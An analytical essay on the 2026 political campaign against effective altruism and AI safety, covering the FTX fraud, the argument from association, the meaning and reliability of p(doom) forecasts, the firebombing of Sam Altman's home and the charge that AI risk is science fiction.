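Most people who heard of effective altruism in 2022 probably heard of it because of Sam Bankman-Fried. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". He became the movement's best-known champion and an early investor in Anthropic. Then his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. A jury convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

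The movement had grown steadily until 2022, AFP reports, and the collapse did it great harm. Robinson says it recovered after several difficult years, citing attendance at its New York conference in October 2026. The collapse is still a sensitive subject, however. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Manifund, which raises money for projects in the movement, had recently caused considerable uproar by hiring Caroline Ellison. She ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and was also convicted of fraud.

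How badly the fraud reflects on effective altruism depends on why it happened. Bankman-Fried may simply have used a reputation for generosity to help him swindle people, in which case effective altruists were among those he fooled. More troublingly, the movement's way of thinking may have made fraud easier to excuse. If each dollar donated saves a measurable fraction of a life, someone may persuade himself that raising a great many dollars justifies breaking a promise. The Economist, in a broadly sympathetic leader, concedes that the movement's calculations play down duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. One case can't establish that the ideas caused the crime, but it does show that the movement's leading figures misjudged a man whose money they welcomed.

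Critics on the left object more broadly to rich patrons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, contends that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth and power. This complaint would apply even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. It also reaches a different audience from the Trump administration's, so AI safety advocates with ties to the movement can expect suspicion from both parties.

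### The campaign of 2026

Conservative media had connected effective altruism with AI policy at least a year before the Pentagon did. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a former Defense Department official who accused Jason Matheny of setting out to "infiltrate" think tanks and government with people who shared his "AI-doomerism". Matheny heads the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. The evidence was a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that government offered them "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even junior posts could carry great influence. RAND replied that he wanted talented young people to enter public service and that it does not approach AI mainly as an existential threat. Matheny gave the speech openly, and many causes urge their supporters to take government jobs, but critics can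 fairly point out that he recommended those jobs to his audience "as effective altruists".

The Trump administration attacked AI safety and effective altruism within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. On September 14, President Trump said of the idea that AI would take over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax." At about the same time, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration's posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organizations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".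 Later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called effective altruism "defective altruism", and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military contractor Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

On September 24, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) published extracts from a memo that was circulating in the White House. The memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, although later reports, including AFP's, call it a White House memo. He accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network and called the Amodei family's connections to it "The Anthropic knot". He also mentioned Bankman-Fried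 and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, although Curi and Caputo point out that he did not directly tie these three topics to Amodei.

Part of the memo distorts what effective altruists believe. They do hold that a foreigner's life counts as much as a fellow citizen's, and some of them take the suffering of shrimp seriously. Most people feel stronger duties to those close to them, and it is fair to criticize a movement for giving those duties too little weight. But neither these beliefs nor that criticism affects whether an AI system can escape from a test environment.

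The word "cult" appears throughout the campaign. The New York Post wrote of a "wacky cult", and Dossier of a "secular cult" with a "priesthood" that recruits students of science and engineering and sells them a simple answer to every moral question. "Close-knit" fits the facts better. Cults usually demand obedience to a leader and punish dissent severely. Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson, and The Economist's editorial credits its members with enthusiastically debating any topic, however controversial. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". A member's word is weak evidence on this, though, and marriages, shared houses and overlapping employers can make it hard to disagree even without a leader.

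It is hard to tell whether the campaign is working. Forlini says hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, but Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay reached the public in the same fortnight, and no poll can separate their effects from those of the Pentagon's posts. In a survey taken the following month, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, a belief that Trump calls a hoax (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The attacks may have widened this divide between the parties, or it may have been there already.

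### The argument from association

Few officials spell out how the movement's faults are supposed to count against the warnings. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Effective altruism is discredited.
2. Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe come from effective altruism.
3. A warning that comes from a discredited source is itself discredited.
4. So the warnings about AI are discredited.

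People who use the argument usually leave the third premise unsaid, but without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

The word "discredited" in the first premise is too vague to test until someone specifies what the movement is supposed to be unreliable about. FTX is good evidence that effective altruists judged a donor poorly, but not that GiveWell has miscounted the lives saved from malaria. The movement's record on AI is better than its reputation. The Economist's leader calls its success in predicting the rapid progress of AI impressive and notes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on blogs years ago. Singer makes the same point about the attack on Hugging Face. Neither counts the predictions that failed, and people tend to remember the successful ones. The incidents also confirm only the early part of what effective altruists predicted,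 that AI systems would do things their makers did not intend, and don't settle whether this will end in extinction.

The second premise is partly true. Effective altruists paid for much of the early work and supplied many of the researchers. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended the New York conference, told AFP that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. But the idea is older than the movement. Alan Turing raised the possibility in the 1950s, as Singer points out, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about it before Giving What We Can existed. It has also spread far beyond the movement. Many more Americans fear extinction from AI than could explain effective altruism in 2022, although effective altruists may have helped spread the idea to people who had never heard of them.

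Some of the worry about AI has come from inside the Trump administration. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely damage American banks. He and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met other officials almost daily to discuss the risks and consider possible rules. Their concern shows that people with no attachment to effective altruism, and with strong political reasons to keep quiet, can be alarmed by AI too. It doesn't vindicate the larger warning about extinction, which is a far more severe outcome than cyberattacks on banks.

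The third premise commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. A claim's origin does matter, though, to a listener who has nothing else to go on. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and an expert then warns him of one. He believes the expert is twice as likely to give this warning if the danger is real as if it is not, so he doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or nearly 10%. He later learns that the expert belongs to a group whose members would give the warning whatever the facts were. The warning is then no longer evidence either way, so he should go back to 5%. He has no reason to go lower, let alone to conclude that the danger is a hoax.

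Shared money and friendships give the critics a better argument. A hundred experts who reached a view separately are far more persuasive than a hundred who studied together, married one another and took grants from the same foundation. Statisticians can put a number on the loss. If n people make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

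n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a hundred experts and a correlation of just 0.2, that is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five. The 0.2 is invented, and the true correlation among people who warn about AI could be higher or lower. The formula still shows that even mild groupthink makes a long list of names much less informative than it looks.

Jacobin makes a related charge, that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This could discourage dissent in AI safety, because a researcher whose friends and funders all expect catastrophe has a reason to keep quiet if he stops expecting it. A foundation that worries about AI will also look for researchers who already share the worry, and in that case the grant did not cause their opinion. Either way, outsiders hear less dissent than they would in a field with more varied funders.

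He can correct for this by giving more weight to evidence from outside the network. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were well known in computer science long before they signed the 2023 extinction statement. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, could confirm that it happened. The same correction applies to the movement's opponents, many of whom also share an interest. Sacks's firm has stakes in many AI start-ups. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, urges Trump to leave the industry alone. A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous" had also invested in an AI company.

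The Economist's leader concludes that critics who attack AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball".

### Replies, distance and a new name

Singer at first thought the Pentagon's post was satire. His reply rests mainly on the lives saved by the movement's donations and on its early warnings about AI, and he says that he is not a doomer and thinks AI can go well. He also dwells on Trump's low approval ratings and the administration's cuts to foreign aid, answering one argument from association with another. The cuts may well be a disgrace, but they are no more relevant to the danger of AI than Bankman-Fried's fraud is.

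The Centre for Effective Altruism has chosen to explain itself. Robinson told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and he regards the attention as a chance to open up. He also said it would be false to claim that "EA is AI safety", and the spending supports him. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the charity work is a front for a campaign about AI. It will not satisfy the memo's author, whose first complaint was that effective altruists put foreigners before Americans, because their global health work does put foreigners first. Explaining the movement is also slow when nobody has the authority to speak for it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks the lack of a leader is a good thing but admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

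Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Askell said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Those statements, like Dario Amodei's denial that he is a member, may be accurate, but a company that needs to work with a hostile government also has an obvious reason to avoid the label.

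These statements are about a label, while the critics are asking about money, marriages and beliefs. Journalists notice this difference. The Standard's explainer opens with Amodei's denial, then describes the ties that make readers doubt it. A denial that a reporter can immediately qualify does the speaker little good and may make readers wonder what else he is playing down.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave to OpenAI, now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Scribner and Yáñez-Richards mention the change only in passing and give no reason for it, so it would be unfair to assume that the foundation was distancing itself from its past. The new name does little to hide that past, since both reporters print the old name beside it. The change may mainly affect readers who come across an older grant and don't realize that the donor still exists.

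Distancing oneself from effective altruism looks prudent when the speaker really disagrees with the movement and says where, but evasive when he disowns the name and leaves others to report his connections to it. Amodei could say that his brother-in-law co-founded GiveWell, that donors from the movement helped start his company, and that he shares its concern about AI but rejects some of its other views. His opponents would quote what he said about his connections, but they already publish those facts.

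## What "doom" means, and the case against doom talk

People who warn about AI and human extinction make different claims. Some say extinction is possible, some say it is likely, and some say it is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Listeners sometimes also take them to mean that nobody can do anything about it. These claims are all called "doom", although each calls for a different response.

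### From possible to hopeless

Even forecasters who worry little about AI usually give some chance that it will cause extinction. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity. Its superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, cites both figures and criticizes them.

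Several famous warnings are much stronger but still imply that humanity will probably survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

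Fewer people say that extinction is likely. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) published an essay by a researcher who thinks humans may lose control gradually, without a sudden revolt by machines. The researcher writes that extinction "could be more likely than not" and wants an international ban on more powerful AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are close to certain of doom if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under current conditions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built such an AI "under present conditions". Aaron Scher, who works at Soares's institute, MIRI, told the broadcaster TVW that superintelligence would go "catastrophically wrong" if humanity built it with current methods. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's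 board in September 2026, makes a milder prediction. Without better alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die".

The condition makes a large difference to the overall risk. If extinction could come only through superintelligence, its probability would be the chance that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but sees only a 10% chance that governments will let anyone build it, gets 9.5%. Someone who is certain that a company will build it, and sees a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, gets 10%. Their totals are almost the same, but the first person should campaign for a ban and the second should probably work on making AI safer.

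Hardly any prominent campaigners say nothing can help. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest the following month. They would have had little reason to do this if they thought the outcome was settled.

### The "doomer" label

"Doomer" covers nearly everyone in the last few paragraphs, which makes it useful to opponents. Many safety researchers object to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but the shared label can make that objection seem to apply to a researcher who puts the risk at 3%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence but calls the situation "very dire" and urges readers to take jobs in alignment. Christiano long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change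 of mind should interest people who found Yudkowsky too extreme, but they won't notice it if they think of both men only as doomers.

The label also obscures how much some critics concede. The psychologist Steven Pinker is one of several who try to separate AI safety from AI doom, a distinction he draws in the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The distinction works better for ideas than for people, since someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic belongs in both camps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. Yet in the newsletter's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* they say that governments drastically underinvest in protection against other AI risks. They even think that Amodei's fear of AI agents taking over the whole internet deserves study. Texas Public Radio's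 *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions, while most coverage describes two sides.

### What a p(doom) figure means

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to an existential catastrophe from AI. It expresses how strongly they believe one will happen. Nobody calculates it from past catastrophes, the way an insurer calculates the risk of a car crash from past crashes. There is also no agreed definition of the catastrophe.

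Published figures for "doom" differ in which outcomes they cover and what they assume about AI progress. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes a forecast by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that covers much more than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an expert median that depends on how fast AI improves.

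| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Period and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | no date given |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date given |
| Buck Shlegeris | about 20% | misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | one year |
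| Tournament's AI experts (median) | 3% | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 |
| Institute's later expert panel (median) | 10% | AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 |

Suppose Ruth and Karim both say 10%. Ruth means what Hubinger means, that AI will kill everyone within ten years, while Karim means what the institute's panel means. To compare the two figures, Karim has to turn his into an answer to Ruth's question.

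1. **The condition.** He thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and would put the risk at 2% if progress were slower. His overall figure is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.
2. **The outcome.** Most catastrophes would leave survivors. The tournament's forecasters gave 2.1% to an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity and 0.38% to extinction, or about 18% as much. Using the same ratio, Karim gets 6% × 0.18, or about 1.1%.
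3. **The period.** He thinks a quarter of that risk falls in the next ten years, which leaves about 0.3%.

Ruth therefore thinks extinction in the next decade is more than thirty times as likely as Karim does. The even odds, the 2% and the quarter are invented, but other plausible values would also leave their estimates far apart.

Reporters and campaigners make the same mistake when they pass figures on. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) said an Anthropic whistleblower had forecast a more than 10% chance of this happening before the next football World Cup. It had apparently combined Hubinger's figure with Jacob Coxon's date, the end of the decade. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, about 4% would fall before the summer of 2030. Scher said the survey of AI researchers showed a typical estimate of about a 10% chance that AI "kills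 us all", but the question had also covered permanent disempowerment.

Even a p(doom) of zero can mislead. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed a podcast host who put his p(doom) for 2050 at "literally zero" but also saw a 5% chance that silicon would have replaced every human body by then. The host evidently didn't count that as doom, but many people would.

Yudkowsky himself wants people to stop using the term "p(doom)". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his complaint that people trade these estimates at parties, just as they used to trade made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI. He would rather ask what minimum policy someone thinks would prevent extinction. Safety researchers who discussed his complaint on the forum LessWrong were divided. One thought it perfectly reasonable to ask about the chance of an AI takeover, as long as people distinguish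 between takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable.

### Do the forecasts rest on anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper objection, which better definitions would not remove. They published it in 2024 and reposted it with a new preface in *AI as Normal Technology* in September 2026, under the title "AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy".

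A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or to a theory, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and no adequate theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. By contrast, scientists can estimate the danger from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how the energy of an impact relates to its frequency. Forecasters of AI extinction are left with personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' reasons and concluded that they weren't "drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that made their hunches better than anyone else's.

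Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that when a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, people can check whether about 17% of all the things he rated at 17% came true. Nobody can do this for extinction. A good record on ordinary events is also little evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of everything. Another is just as good but never goes below 1%, even for events with a chance of one in a million. On a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which of them was better. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

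The spread of the forecasts supports them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament's forecasters had also disagreed about AI and other unprecedented events, but had largely agreed where there was clear past data. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the effective altruism forum, concedes that none of the combined forecasts of extinction look reliable.

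*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgment, since "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Numbers make disagreements easier to examine. In the reply's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1% chance. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, so his overall risk must already be at least ten times the figure he gave. The product manager seems not to have noticed this inconsistency, but nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

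A reader of the original essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government relies on somebody's judgment about the danger whether it restricts AI or leaves it alone.

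Their objection does succeed against anyone who presents a p(doom) as a measurement. Listeners often take it for one, and they react differently to similar figures. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her figure was only 15%. Axios compared a 10% risk to boarding a plane when Boeing's head of safety puts the odds of catastrophe at one in ten. A figure is more useful when the speaker sets out the steps behind it, because a sceptic can then dispute a particular step. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) does this by classifying the ways humanity might survive and basing rough estimates on them.

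### Fatalism

People who think they are going to die whatever they do may stop trying to prevent it. The Irish Times asked, half in jest, why anyone should pay into a pension. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told the paper that forecasts of doom do more harm than good.

A 10% chance of extinction is no reason to stop saving for a pension, since it leaves a 90% chance of growing old and needing the money. Fatalism only makes sense for someone who thinks disaster is both nearly certain and impossible to prevent, and even Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts extinction only if someone builds superintelligence. A frightened reader can easily miss that condition, and a campaigner who leaves it out presents extinction as inevitable.

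In The Argument's poll, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. Fatalism or a sense that the danger is remote could explain this equally well. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, thinks helplessness is the main obstacle. He told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

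### Warnings that pass their date

People who give a date, as Coxon did, risk being wrong in public. Two days after Coxon's post, Marcus (2026) told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about extinction by 2030, and said that end-of-the-world fantasies had made AI's real harms worse. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would match a top company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Wennerberg's account of the forecast begins, "The AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines." Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes from writers who have spent years arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse and see the same habits in talk about AI.

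Logically, a decade without catastrophe would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's view, because he thinks humanity will quite likely survive. A listener might start by giving even odds to Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of doom and a sceptic's 0.1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the chance that Hubinger was right falls only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

Short deadlines damage a forecaster's credibility much more. If he gave 20% for each of five consecutive years and nothing happened, the same listener's confidence in him would fall from 50% to about 25%, because if he were right, the chance of getting through all five years would have been only 0.8⁵, or 33%. Most people don't do such sums, but they are likely to remember that somebody said AI would kill us all by 2030, even if he said "could".

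Sceptics also have past predictions to answer for. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker of having doubted, with each new generation of models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. A failed prediction about the environment is a reason to ask exactly how an AI disaster is supposed to happen, as the Breakthrough writers recommend, but it doesn't show that a prediction about AI will fail.

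A partial remedy is to forecast earlier events that people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, provided the forecaster defines them clearly. A forecaster who warns that agents will break out of test environments within two years can gain or lose trust in time to matter. Forecasting extinction can only lose trust, because nobody would be alive to see the forecast come true.

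### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI chief executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

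He was certainly thinking about human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", an essay he wrote earlier that year, which warned that AI would wipe out humanity and praised the warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas. But no court has yet established his motive or his guilt. In June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had called his hotel, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a July 8 hearing where new details about his mental health emerged.

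Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, said he had never been one of its activists, and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for".

People soon disagreed about who else was to blame. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him, which he called "incendiary", but later withdrew the word. He granted that fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable consequence of raising the alarm before building a broad movement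 that could turn people's anger into political action. It also observed that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners rarely say that a few named executives may kill everyone within ten years.

Someone who believes that has a motive for violence that a person worried about biased hiring software lacks, but he would still need to believe that an attack would work. Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument suggests it wouldn't. They argue that everyone dies if *anyone* builds superintelligence, and killing one executive leaves his competitors free to build it. Their reasoning leads instead to laws and treaties that bind every company.

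The anger also has sources other than fear of extinction. Transformer found that people in AI safety condemned the attack while many outsiders celebrated it online. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees over a supposed theft.

Safety groups have sometimes had to enforce the difference between warning people of a danger and telling them to attack someone. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

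PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act on them. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but its moderators did have a chance to intervene when Moreno-Gama wrote in December that it was "time to actually act". One of them warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, though if he is guilty, the warning didn't stop him.

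## The objection that AI risk is science fiction

Some people reject the warnings without arguing about probabilities at all. They say that the whole idea is science fiction, by which they may mean any of three things:

- **Resemblance.** The scenario is like the plot of a film.
- **Cause.** People believe in the danger because they have seen such films.
- **Evidence.** Nothing outside fiction suggests that it could happen.

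Films have featured pandemics and video calls as well as time travel, so a forecast's resemblance to a film doesn't show whether it will come true. The resemblance is still a reason for caution, because writers add elements to make a story more dramatic. A forecast that depends on those elements, such as a machine that hates people, deserves suspicion. A reader can test the forecast by removing them and seeing whether any danger remains.

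*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps people's arguments about AI risk, describes the argument that fear of AI comes from culture and not from a rational assessment of the risk. On this account, a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. People also treat robots as if they were human and overestimate their intelligence. Only two speakers in the material made this argument. If they are right, the large number of people who fear AI is not evidence that it is dangerous, just as an expert's warning is not evidence if he would have given it whatever the facts were. This removes one reason to believe AI is dangerous but doesn't show that it is safe.

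Only the claim about evidence would count directly against the warning. Its strength depends on what evidence one would expect to have by now, and nobody can point to earlier extinctions caused by AI. Bengio (2024) grants that experts disagree about the probabilities, but argues that extinction would be so catastrophic that it needs special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". This is a good argument for studying the risk but a weaker one for halting AI development, which would require far greater sacrifices.

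### Why some Americans disagreed in 2023

The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults on June 2–3, 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on extinction. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023), posted on August 15, describes Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey of 1,101 new respondents from Prolific, a survey recruitment website. The researchers sorted the written explanations of the 342 respondents who disagreed into themes, and one answer could count under several.

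| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it (not sentient, for instance) | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

About ten people mentioned science fiction, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. One thought that the worriers "watch a little too many sci fi movies", which is a claim about what causes the worry. Another pointed out that a topic's popularity in fiction doesn't make it likely in reality, which is true but leaves open how likely it is. A third, whose answer the researchers put in the "control" category, made a claim about the evidence, dismissing "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis".

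The low figure may understate how often people think of films. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, and someone with the Terminator in mind could have written only that AI won't cause extinction. The statement's wording also affected the answers, since many respondents objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The sample was young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight it. The survey is best read as a record of what some sceptical Americans wrote in the summer of 2023, when the AI most of them knew was a chatbot.

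Some of these sceptics seem to have been rejecting the danger as films portray it. They wrote that AI has no reason to take over because it has no emotions, or that it would need a body to do so. Robots in films usually have emotions and bodies, but the argument safety researchers make doesn't depend on AI having either.

### What stories teach people to expect

The fear of intelligent machines is much older than cinema. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, go back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes loyal golden handmaidens, with understanding and speech, to help him at his forge. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, describes the less happy stories that followed. Medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon had a reputation for building bronze heads that could answer any question,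 and in the tales the head usually came to a bad end. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters. This history still gives some support to those who call the fear cultural, because people felt it before they could have had any evidence about AI.

Hopes and fears about intelligent machines tend to come in pairs. Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* draws on a survey of 300 works, some of them non-fiction. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant, and they hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. The Royal Society also lists the hope for powerful new means of defence and the fear that machines will enslave or destroy us. The difference between each hope and its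 matching fear is whether people control the machines. In a lecture, Dihal explains that it is hard to have the hopes without the fears because the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also give it the autonomy to refuse.

According to the workshops, fictional AI looks human for mostly practical reasons. People take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors. Stories also need conflict, because a world where nothing goes wrong is dull. So in a common plot, a machine suddenly develops a mind of its own and turns on its makers until a hero defeats it. People used to this plot may expect to recognise a dangerous AI when it appears, and expect someone to stop it in time.

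News pictures have reinforced the link between AI risk and science fiction, though perhaps less than critics suppose. The workshop report called the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British news outlets writing about AI safety. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk included a Terminator. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) counted the objects in 818 pictures from articles on AI in six German quality newspapers and magazines. People, usually the subjects of the articles, made up 44% of the pictured objects in 2019 and 45% in the year after ChatGPT's launch. Robots' share fell from 16% to 7%, but 97% of the later robots were humanoid.

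The number of robots pictured still rose, from about 35 (16% of 219 objects) to 67, because the number of pictures more than quadrupled. A regular reader may therefore have seen more robots, among many more pictures of other things. These publications may also be unusually sober. An earlier automated study, which Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues summarise, found that robots were the most common type of image in AI news and became more common between 2015 and 2019, though that study did not fully identify the outlets it covered.

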